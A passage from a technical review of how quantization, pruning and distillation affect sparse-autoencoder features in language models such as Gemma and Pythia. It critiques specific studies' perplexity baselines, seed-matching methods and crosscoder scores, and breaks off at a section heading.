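At 6 bits or more, nearly all the features that failed to survive were only degraded. Duan describes them as blurred, since a feature with a correlation of 0.7 is neither the original feature nor pure noise. *Saying, Not Knowing* proposes that blurring might matter most when a model has to combine many features, which could explain why quantized models lose the definitions of rare words. If a definition depends on ten features, and each is independently read correctly 90% of the time, all ten will be correct only 35% of the time. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the study didn't examine hidden states.

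The percentage of features that survive depends heavily on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cut-off of 0.80, 73% with 0.85, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. For Gemma at 7 bits, the median feature had a correlation of 0.950, so raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase the share of features that fail from 19% to about half. At 6 bits, Gemma's median was 0.903, almost exactly at the 0.90 cut-off. That cut-off is arbitrary, so a report of feature survival should also give the median correlation.

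The choice of layer matters even more. Duan repeated the Pythia test at the third layer and found that 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% at the fifth. Survival declines at both layers as precision falls, which Duan takes as a sign that the pattern isn't specific to one layer. But someone who checked only the third layer would have approved a 5-bit model whose perplexity had risen by 71%. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, although this is a large jump for two layers. Testing all six layers would show whether the damage grows steadily or appears at one layer.

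### Weak features fail first

Duan used only statistics of the original model to predict, quite accurately, which features would survive at 6 bits. A logistic regression on each feature's rarity, mean activation, peak activation, and peak-to-mean ratio had an AUC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. Among the quarter of features with the lowest peaks, 13% survived on Pythia and 5% on Gemma, while among the quarter with the highest peaks, 96% and 92% survived.

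A simple model shows why strength should matter. Suppose a feature fires with strength $a$ on a share $f$ of tokens, and compression adds an independent error of typical size $\sigma$ whenever it fires. Then

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{a^2(1-f)}}}.$$

With an error of 2, a rare feature of strength 10 has a correlation of 0.98 and counts as surviving, while a rare feature of strength 3 has a correlation of 0.83 and counts as degraded. The firing rate hardly affects the result unless the feature is active on a large share of tokens.

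Rarity nevertheless had the largest coefficient in Duan's regression, with rarer features surviving better. This coefficient is hard to interpret, and Duan warns against treating rarity as a separate cause. The regression uses logarithms, and the log of the peak-to-mean ratio is the log peak minus the log mean, so the data can't determine separate coefficients for the peak, the mean and the ratio. Rarity is also related to strength, because if two features have the same mean activation but one fires half as often, it must be twice as strong when it fires. Frequent features also survived less often without any adjustment for the other variables, and tests that match separately trained dictionaries gave results in the same direction.

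Pruning mostly damages the same features as rounding. Duan pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit version, which meant deleting 17.5% of Pythia's weights and about 16% of Gemma's. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% failed under both on Pythia and 79% on Gemma. If failures under the two methods were independent, these overlaps would be about 24% and 37%. On Gemma, practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning, and 79% is about the highest overlap possible because pruning damaged more features than rounding did.

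Duan suggests that a feature's vulnerability depends more on its signal strength than on how the weights change. If so, random noise of the same size should damage the same features, and testing this would be a useful control. Part of the apparent vulnerability may come from the dictionary. Gemma's published SAEs set an activation to zero when it is below a threshold and leave it at full strength otherwise. If the threshold is 3, a small change in the hidden state that lowers a score from 3.1 to 2.9 lowers the reading from 3.1 to 0. Weak features are more likely to be close to their thresholds, so the test may exaggerate how much they have changed inside the model.

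### A baseline perplexity of 458

On Gemma, rounding to 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.6%, while 18.7% of the features fell below 0.9. This is Duan's main evidence that perplexity can miss feature damage. But the original model's perplexity was 458.5, and Duan suspected that the short contexts, blocks of 256 tokens, had inflated the result. A second test used a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. This time quantization lowered perplexity at both precisions, from 46.4 to 43.4 at 7 bits and 44.8 at 6 bits.

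Even the sliding-window perplexity of 46.4 is far too high. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 8.71 for Gemma-2-2B on WikiText-2, and 13.44 after Wanda removed half its weights. In Gupte and colleagues' experiments, a half-pruned Gemma-2-2B had a loss equivalent to a perplexity of about 23, probably on different text. Duan's uncompressed model therefore did much worse than both half-pruned models. Its sliding-window loss was 1.67 nats per token higher than a perplexity of 8.71 implies.

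Short contexts can't be the main reason, because nearly every token in the sliding-window test had at least 1,536 tokens of context. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also reports a strangely high baseline perplexity of 410 for Gemma 2 2B, and suggests that its 256-token contexts may be partly responsible. But Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in the same study, so the problem seems to be particular to Gemma.

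A likely cause is a missing start token. Gemma expects a special token at the beginning of every text. Duan doesn't mention one, and both of Duan's tests cut a continuous stream of tokens into pieces. Unless the code adds the start token to each piece, at most the first piece has it. Other people have made this mistake:

- After saishf, in *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, questioned the model's low results on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the staff traced the problem to a missing start token, which they described as the most likely cause, and ran the evaluations again.
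- Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* puts adding the start token first in its list of fixes for training the earlier Gemma models.
- The perplexity tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantized models, originally left it out too, until ggerganov (2023), in *llama : require first token to be BOS*, added it to every chunk of text.

This fault could distort the feature results as well as the perplexity. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examined Gemma 7B, an earlier model in which many attention heads attend to the start token when they aren't needed. Without that token, attention was more evenly distributed over the rest of the text, and the effect of changing a single word ("greatest" to "best") spread further through the hidden states. If rounding errors also spread further, Duan's survival figures for Gemma are too low. However, *House of Cards* (2024) found that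 Gemma-2-2B doesn't concentrate attention on the first token, with or without a start token, so this mechanism may not apply to it, even if a missing token still hurts its predictions.

Duan's checks couldn't have revealed a fault of this kind, because comparing the original model with itself gives a perfect correlation however badly the text is prepared. The fault could also affect the feature survival results, since the hidden states came from the same sort of 256-token blocks. Duan argues that feature survival doesn't depend on how perplexity is measured, but this is true only of the formula for survival.

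It is less clear how a missing start token would produce an *improvement* at 7 bits. Duan suggests that rounding may act as mild regularization but hasn't established a mechanism. The improvement is repeatable, at 6.3% to 6.7% in five samples of the text. But all five used the same rounded weights, so they don't show whether another rounding error of the same size would help. In the sliding-window test, the gain was 0.067 nats, about 4% of the extra loss, so a change that happened to undo a small part of the fault would be enough to produce it. A user's model card, *gemma4 e2b exp quant*, shows the same odd pattern for a newer Gemma, with a very high baseline of 108.5 that improves slightly to 107.6 after quantization. This is weak evidence, but unexpected gains from quantization are a good reason to check the baseline first.

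The Pythia results support a more modest version of the claim. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by only 2.3%, which many testers would accept, while 13.7% of features fell below 0.9. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 14.7%, so a tester tracking it would have seen a problem before most features had failed. Repeating the Gemma test properly should take little computing time, since Duan's whole project took about 24 hours. The first step would be to add the start token to every block and check that the sliding-window perplexity falls to around 9.

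### Simulated rounding and deployed quantizers

Duan's compression was also simpler than the methods most people would use. The code rounded the weights to a grid, with one spacing for each output channel, and then converted them back to ordinary floating-point numbers. One unusually large weight therefore makes the grid coarser for every other weight in its channel. Deployed formats often give each small group of weights its own spacing, and GPTQ and AWQ take further steps to reduce the error that rounding causes.

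The difference is probably large at 4 bits. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, tested the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models using bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. At 4 bits, their cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 2.0% and 2.7%. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, a 2% rise would increase perplexity by about 5%. The perplexity of Duan's 4-bit models rose by 46% and 371%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but we shouldn't assume that only 12% of features survive in an ordinary 4-bit model. None of these studies tracked individual features under a deployed quantizer.

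### Rebuilding compressed hidden states with the original SAE

Several studies ask an easier question: can the original's SAE still reconstruct the compressed model's hidden states? The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state for token $t$, $\hat{h}_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Zero is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 1.

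| Model | Compression | FVU before | FVU after | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.011 | 0.024 | perplexity 64 → 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.011 | 0.077 | perplexity 64 → over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.267 | 0.373 | perplexity 410 → 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.267 | 0.533 | perplexity 410 → 303,290 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4-bit | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | cross-entropy +2.0% |
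| Gemma 3 12B | 4-bit | 0.0042 | 0.0044 | cross-entropy +2.7% |

The pruning results come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, which concludes that existing SAEs remain usable after pruning with Wanda, at least up to moderate sparsity. The first row is a strong argument against using FVU to judge whether an SAE remains usable. The pruned Gemma 3 1B could barely predict text, yet the original's SAE explained 97.6% of the variance in its hidden states. Only 30.6% of the original's features had a match in a new SAE trained on this pruned model.

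Gupte and colleagues compared the original SAE with one trained for the compressed model. They pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and measured how well each SAE reconstructed the hidden states at layer 12. The original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%, so retraining helped very little. The gap was wider for the MLP output alone, at 63.1% against 75.0%. That comparison is doubtful because the model's loss without any SAE should be the same in both cases, but it is 5.056 for the original SAE and 3.125 for the new one.

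The study helps someone decide whether to train a new SAE for a pruned model, but it can't show how much pruning hurt reconstruction because it gives no figures for the original SAE on the *unpruned* model. Its 86.7% is also hard to reconcile with the third row of the table, where an SAE for the same model and layer explained only 62.7% after 50% Wanda pruning. The two studies may have used different SAEs. The lower figure could also be another sign that Gemma 2 wasn't running properly in the study with the baseline of 410.

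### Good reconstruction with damaged features

FVU can stay low after serious damage because it gives the most weight to large components of the hidden state. Suppose a few strong directions account for 98% of the variance and 1,000 small features share the other 2% equally. If the SAE stops reconstructing 500 of the small features, FVU rises by only 0.01. Gemma 3 1B may be close to this situation, since its SAE explained 98.9% of the variance with only about 11 active entries per token.

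A more basic problem is that FVU compares the compressed model's hidden states with reconstructions of those same states and doesn't use the original's hidden states at all. In the eight-token example, the compressed model failed to activate the feature on token 8. The SAE can still reconstruct that hidden state perfectly, because the feature is absent from it. It can also reconstruct the false activation on token 5. Reconstruction error could therefore be zero on all eight tokens even though the correlation is 0.75.

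The LessWrong post tried to rule out the possibility that compression had changed the hidden states too little to notice. It found that their movement was 1.1 to 1.9 times as large as the SAE's usual reconstruction error, and concluded that the SAE had absorbed a real disturbance. But when a hidden state moves, an SAE keeps its reconstruction error down by changing which entries are active, or how strongly. At least some of the disturbance has therefore probably become altered feature readings, which a feature test should detect. The post does say that accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the SAE identifies features correctly, and recommends comparing the features directly.

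Two other results from Gupte and colleagues show that reconstruction is a crude measure. Replacing the pruned Gemma's layer-12 hidden states with the new SAE's reconstructions changed the model's output by 0.219 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.114 nats for the original SAE. Yet the new SAE's reconstructions were closer to the hidden states on average. The researchers also pruned the SAEs themselves. On GPT-2, they could delete up to 90% of an SAE's weights with only a slight increase in reconstruction loss for hidden states and MLP outputs, but some dictionary entries probably responded to different inputs after that.

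### New features and narrower students

A fixed dictionary has no entry for a feature that first appears in the compressed model. For example, a pruned model that gets further training might learn a new way to recognise legal French. The SAE would either leave the new direction in its reconstruction error or spread it over unrelated entries, whose correlations would then fall. Duan's test can also miss changes in existing entries. It selects features by their firing rate in the original, so it leaves out an entry that was silent before compression but fires constantly afterwards.

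The teacher's dictionary, like its probes, doesn't fit a distilled student of a different width. Even at equal width, a change of coordinates could make nearly every feature look damaged when measured with the teacher's SAE. A tester could first map the student's states to the teacher's, as with probes. But a low correlation might then result from a poor map, and the map could also produce a high one by reassembling the feature from related information in the student. Training a separate SAE on the student avoids the map, but the tester then has to match its entries to the teacher's.

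## Comparing dictionaries trained separately on each model

A new SAE trained on the compressed model can find features that formed during compression, and this works whatever the compressed model's width. But the tester must match the new SAE's features to those of the original model's SAE, and even two SAEs trained on the *same* model learn partly different features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* uses this method and reports that most features survive mild pruning and that rare features survive best. Both results may largely reflect the random initialisation of its SAEs.

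### Pairing features by direction or by activation

The simplest way to pair features is to compare their directions. Each dictionary entry has a direction of length one, so the cosine similarity of two entries is the dot product of their directions. This comparison works for pruned and quantized models but not for a student with a different width.

The alternative is to run both models on the same tokens and correlate the activations of their dictionary entries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired the features of different language models this way. This works even if the models' hidden states differ in width, but matching rare features takes a lot of text. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is active only about ten times in a million.

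Either method can mislead on its own. Two features can point the same way but fire on different tokens, or fire on the same tokens but point in different directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that combines the two. Suppose we replace everything that one feature adds to the hidden states with what its match adds. As a fraction of the first feature's squared contribution, the error is

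$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the overall strength of the match relative to the first feature. Deleting the feature altogether ($r = 0$) gives an error of 1. A match with a direction cosine of 0.7 that fires identically gives an error of 0.6. If $\rho$ is also 0.7, the error is 1.02, so using the match is slightly worse than having no feature at all. Most studies of separately trained dictionaries count a direction cosine of 0.7 as a match, which is fairly loose.

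Li also tested whether matched features have the same effect on an image model's output. He removed a feature from one SAE and, separately, its best match from an SAE trained with another random seed (which sets the starting weights), then compared how the output changed. Removing the match closely reproduced the original feature's effect in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. It did so in none of the pairs when the second SAE had random directions.

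*How Pruning Reshapes Features* counts only mutual nearest neighbours. Two features match if each is the other's most similar feature and their cosine is at least 0.7. Here are made-up cosines between three features of an original model and three of a compressed one:

| Original feature | Compressed 1 | Compressed 2 | Compressed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Par ces motifs" | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Legal French | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
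| Legal English | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

"Par ces motifs" and the first compressed feature are each other's closest counterparts, with a similarity above 0.7, so they match. The legal French feature is also closest to the first compressed feature, but that one is closer to "par ces motifs", so legal French has no match. Legal English and the third compressed feature are each other's closest counterparts, but their similarity is below 0.7. The survival rate is therefore one in three. It would be two in three if an original feature only needed a similarity above 0.7 with some compressed feature.

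### Survival after pruning

The researchers used magnitude pruning and Wanda to delete between 20% and 60% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each original and pruned model, they trained three to five SAEs on the hidden states of one middle layer. Each SAE's dictionary had eight times as many entries as the hidden state had dimensions, with 64 active on each token. The table shows the reported survival rates, with perplexity for comparison. The original models had perplexities of 64 (Gemma 3 1B), 410 (Gemma 2 2B) and 18 (Llama 3.2 1B).

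| Model | Weights deleted | Survival, magnitude | Perplexity, magnitude | Survival, Wanda | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 73.2% | 94 | 83.9% | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52.1% | 333 | 66.9% | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 1.2% | over 1,000,000 | 17.3% | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21.3% | 2,359 | 79.4% | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51.1% | 2,583 | 71.1% | 53 |

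Survival was higher with Wanda in every row, and the researchers recommend it to anyone who wants to keep a model interpretable. They also write that Wanda raised perplexity less throughout, but their figures for Gemma 3 contradict this. With 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights deleted, perplexity was two to three times as high with Wanda as with magnitude pruning. At 20% and 30%, Wanda therefore preserved that model's features better even though it did more harm to its predictions.

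The last row is also strange, because half of Llama's features apparently survived magnitude pruning even though it raised perplexity 146-fold and left the model useless.

The most surprising finding came when the researchers sorted the original model's features into five equal groups by firing rate and measured survival in each.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
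| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |

In 11 of 17 pruning conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. A logistic regression predicted which features would survive with an AUC of about 0.80, using only the firing rate and the share of deleted weights. The researchers suggest that frequent features encode generic information and depend on weights shared with many other features, so deleting weights is more likely to disrupt them. They suggest that rare features depend on more specialised sets of weights.

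### The seed baseline

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, which the researchers treat as a noise floor. The original and mildly pruned models matched on 50% to 80% of features, 18 to 29 times as many, so the researchers conclude that their measurements reflect real effects of pruning.

A pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. If every SAE started from an independent random initialization, the match between two SAEs trained on the same model would therefore be roughly the highest match to expect after pruning. A match of 50% to 80% suggests that the SAEs for the original and pruned models shared something that the SAEs with different seeds did not.

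The obvious candidate is the seed itself. The paper describes the comparisons as using "seed 0 as the reference", which most naturally means that the researchers compared the original's seed-0 SAE with each pruned model's seed-0 SAE, though the paper doesn't state outright that the SAEs shared a seed. If so, every entry started training with a perfect match (a cosine of 1) in the other dictionary, whereas two random directions in Gemma 3's 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

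A shared initialization matters only if the directions stay close to it during training. Suppose two SAEs start with the same direction, and each SAE's copy drifts until its cosine with the original is $c$. If the two drifts are unrelated, the cosine between the trained directions is about $c^2$, so they still meet a matching threshold of 0.7 if $c$ is at least 0.84. If the drifts are similar, which is likely when both models process the same text, the directions can move further and still match.

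An SAE's directions can stay close to their starting values even after tens of millions of training tokens. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 500 million tokens. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved. After 10%, or 50 million tokens, the cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated around 0.8.

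The SAEs in the pruning study had about that much training in total, 41 to 82 million tokens (20,000 steps of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens each). They also had a quarter of the learning rate, and their training text was only 1.5 million tokens long, so they saw it dozens of times. Llama's SAEs had only 12,000 steps. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, so the drift may not have been the same, but short training would explain both odd numbers. The match between two SAEs would still depend largely on their starting weights, so SAEs with the same seed would match well and SAEs with different seeds would hardly match.

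It could also explain why rare features survive best. In this kind of SAE, reconstruction error adjusts an entry's direction only on tokens where the entry is active. With 64 of Gemma 3's 9,216 entries active at a time, an average entry would receive at least 280,000 such adjustments during training. An entry that fires on one token in 10,000 would receive as few as 4,100, all from the same 150 or so tokens. The rarest entries should therefore stay closest to their starting directions and match best, whether or not pruning spared anything in the model. (The researchers did reset entries that had stopped firing altogether, which would weaken the effect for those entries.)

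This objection to the pruning study is an inference, but other researchers have raised it about other work. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, was initialised with the same random seed. They warn that another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined a type of SAE designed to learn the same features every time, and concluded that its stability "largely reflects the shared initialization".

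The shared start was the same at every level of pruning, so it doesn't explain why Gemma 3's survival rate fell from 73.2% to 1.2% as magnitude pruning deleted more weights. That decline probably reflects growing damage to the model. The survival rates may therefore be useful for ranking degrees of pruning, but not for estimating how many features a pruned model keeps.

Duan found the same tendency in rare features with a fixed dictionary, which is independent support for the finding because there is no second SAE to share a starting point. Two checks that need little compute would help separate the explanations. One is to measure how far each direction moved from its starting point, and the other is to train a seed-0 SAE on a version of the model with random weights. If that SAE's rare features also "survived", the cause would have to be the shared starting point.

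### Features that depend on the seed

Using different seeds alone wouldn't fix the pruning study, because a measure on which the original model scores 3% against itself can't detect much further loss. Longer training helps. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their features, even though the matching rule was stricter than the pruning study's and required both the encoder and decoder directions to match. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%.

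Larger dictionaries generally match less closely. For one family of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of entries that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 entries to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768.

A feature that appears in only one SAE can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on the same model. One had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. If the second SAE had been trained on a compressed version of the model, a tester might have reported that compression destroyed the legal feature.

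In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random start, and counted how often each feature had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

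Rare features were less reproducible. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to have counterparts, although the relationship wasn't steady, and many features without counterparts fired fairly often. This makes the pruning result look even more suspicious, because if rare features are hard to find twice in the same model, an 87% or 96% match for the rarest fifth after pruning is difficult to explain unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

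A missing counterpart may also mean that the two SAEs represent the same information differently. Suppose one SAE has an entry pointing straight ahead, and the other has two entries, one 50 degrees to the left and one 50 degrees to the right. Each of the two has a cosine of 0.64 with the first SAE's entry, so neither matches it, but equal amounts of them add up to the same direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this. Their unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were largely the same across seeds.

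The effect also appeared in artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the data contained them in every run. A low match rate after compression could therefore be partly due to features that the compressed model still has but the new SAE divides up differently.

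Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. The SAEs in the main GPT-2 experiment, like those in the pruning study, kept the 64 largest activations for each token. In SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But with about the same number of active entries, these SAEs explained less of the variance (83% against 89%), which may be acceptable when the goal is to compare two models.

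### Dictionaries of random networks

Reading a dictionary's entries to see whether they make sense is not a sufficient check, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled entry based on text where it fired, then tried to use the description to recognise other places where it fired. In many settings, especially with larger models, entries from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

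However, the random networks' entries were simpler. They tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and didn't become more abstract in later layers as the trained model's did. As with probes on random networks, an SAE can find a clean "feature" for a word from the word vectors alone.

Korznikov and colleagues instead made the *SAE* partly random by forcing each entry's direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions of these entries were almost as accurate as those for a normal SAE (0.88 against 0.90), and the entries were about as useful for editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE can therefore stay close to its random start and still pass the usual quality checks, so passing them wouldn't show that the SAEs in the pruning study had moved far from theirs.

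Agreement across seeds is a better test than whether entries have accurate descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of entries that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although many entries still had accurate descriptions.

### Crosscoders and distilled reasoning models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether, because it is a single dictionary trained on two models at once. Given the hidden states $h^A$ and $h^B$ of models A and B on the same token, it computes one list of activations from both, then reconstructs each hidden state separately:

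$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^A h^A + W_E^B h^B + b), \qquad \hat{h}^A = W_D^A z + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = W_D^B z + b^B.$$

Every entry therefore has one activation but two directions, $d_A$ and $d_B$, one for each model. The models can have different widths, and the lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the entry. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, summarise this as

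$$\text{share of B} = \frac{\lVert d_B \rVert}{\lVert d_A \rVert + \lVert d_B \rVert}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the models use the entry equally. A score near 0 means only model A uses it, and a score near 1 means only model B does.

They applied this to the Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from R1, the same kind of student that Tsatsos probed. Model A was the ordinary Qwen model and model B was DeepSeek's version. Each crosscoder had 32,768 entries and was trained on 200 million tokens of reasoning text and 200 million of general text.

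Most entries scored about 0.5, and the number of entries fell exponentially towards either end of the scale. The entries most specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, often at the word "Wait", and one for checking a calculation. The average score was clearly higher for the 14-billion-parameter pair, so larger students may develop more new features.

Some entries specific to the *ordinary* model also fired on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these only recognise words such as "wait". To test what the entries do, they removed those that fired most often on words like "Wait" and "Therefore" and scored above 0.5. The distilled model became much less likely to produce these words, while the ordinary model hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that the entries matter in the distilled model, but weaker evidence that the two models differ. The researchers had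 chosen entries with longer directions in the distilled model, so removing them changed its hidden states more.

A score near 1 may also exaggerate how new a feature is. Besides reconstruction error, training penalises the lengths of both directions. Take an entry that fires alone at strength 1, and suppose the feature really has size $a$ in one of the models. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the crosscoder picks the length $x$ that minimises

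$$(a - x)^2 + \lambda x,$$

which is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of size 0.4 in the ordinary model and 2 in the distilled one would get lengths of 0 and 1.5. The score would be 1, as if the ordinary model lacked the feature, when the true sizes give 0.83. Some apparently new features may be old ones that distillation strengthened.

Baek and Tegmark compared each student with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher, R1. Their results therefore concern what training on R1's text adds, and can't show which of R1's features the students failed to acquire or what a model loses when it becomes narrower.

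### Students and teachers in image recognition

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared students with teachers, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The teacher was a ResNet-152, whose last hidden layer outputs 2,048 numbers, and the student was a ResNet-18, whose last hidden layer outputs 512. They also trained ResNet-18 models without a teacher, a control that most of the probing experiments lacked. There were 20 models of each kind.

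One comparison of distilled students, teachers and ordinary ResNet-18 models used the 50 directions along which each model's last hidden layer varied most, instead of SAE features. Directions from different models were grouped together if they were active on the same images, and each group counted as one feature. Students shared 170 features with teachers, while ordinary ResNet-18 models shared 96. Since students and ordinary models have the same architecture, this is good evidence that distillation brings a student's main features closer to the teacher's.

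Kang and Kim also report that students used about 60 features per image, teachers 59 and ordinary models 71. They conclude that a teacher guides its students towards a smaller, more reusable set of features, but the figures count every feature that *at least one* of the 20 models used on an image. No single model can have used 60, because each contributed only 50 directions.

The ordinary models' higher figure may mean that they differ more from one another, not that each of them uses more features. Suppose each of the 20 models uses 20 features on an image. The total is 20 if they all use the same features, but it could easily reach 70 if each model replaces a few with features of its own. Counting the features each model uses and averaging those counts would show whether the ordinary models use more individually.

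The method is also poorly suited to finding what a narrower student loses. Any competent student is likely to keep the 50 directions with the greatest variation, and both networks have far more than 50 dimensions to store them in. A specialised feature like the one for "par ces motifs" contributes very little variation, so the method would leave it out for both teacher and student.

### Testing a narrower language model

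Sarkar and Deka's Pythia students, which range in width from 1,024 down to 128, would suit a direct test of which features a narrower language model drops. The tester would first train several SAEs on the teacher with different seeds and keep only the features that appear in nearly all of them, which was about half the features in GPT-2. The tester would then train several SAEs on each student, again with different seeds, and pair features by their activations on the same text.

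The match rate between SAEs trained separately on the teacher would give the highest rate to expect between teacher and student. Suppose 90% of the selected features have a counterpart in another SAE trained on the teacher, but only 60% have one in an SAE trained on the student. Then about a third of the features that the method could have found are missing from the student's dictionary. An SAE trained on an untrained network of the student's shape would give the lowest rate to expect, since some features for single words would probably match even there.

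Dictionary size can bias the comparison. Sarkar and Deka's teacher SAE had 32 entries for each dimension of the hidden state. At that ratio, a student of width 128 would get a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Even if the student had kept every feature, those entries could match at most an eighth of the teacher's 32,768 one to one. The test would then seem to confirm that narrow students drop most of their teacher's features, even though the limit came from the dictionary's size. Using 32,768 entries for every model would avoid this, but a dictionary that large might split the narrow student's features more finely than the teacher's.

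With those controls, the pattern of matches could help show whether compression dropped features or blurred them. If features are ranked by importance, a sharp fall in correlations at some rank would suggest dropping, while a gradual decline would suggest blurring.

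## Interventions and attribution: whether features still drive the output

Correlated activations or matching dictionary entries can show that a compressed model still has a feature, but a tester has to intervene to find out whether the feature still affects what the model writes. Steering experiments suggest that 4-bit models still respond to broad directions, such as positive sentiment, much as their originals do. The evidence on pruned models is weaker, because the usual intervention scores don't measure the model's output, and the one pruning study that did measure it added a much larger disturbance of its own.

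### Removing a feature and adding a direction

Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution from the hidden state and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - z_i d_i.$$

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature where it naturally fires. Steering tests whether the later layers respond to a direction, and they may respond even if the model seldom uses it.

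A feature can fire on all the right tokens and lose its effect on the output, because that effect depends on later weights. Suppose the feature for "par ces motifs" fires at strength 4, and the later layers raise the score of "rejette" by 0.5 for each unit of activation. Removing the feature lowers the score by 2, which divides the odds of "rejette" against any other token by 7.4. Now suppose pruning leaves the feature unchanged but deletes some of the later weights that respond to it, so each unit adds only 0.1. The feature's activations still correlate perfectly with the original's, and its direction is the same, but removing it now lowers the score by only 0.4, which divides the odds by 1.5.

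The effect of an ablation can also grow after compression. If the original has a second feature that raises "rejette" whenever the first is missing, removing the first changes little. Once pruning has destroyed this backup, the same ablation has a much larger effect. An increase or decrease in the effect is therefore a sign that the compressed model works differently.

### Perturbation energy

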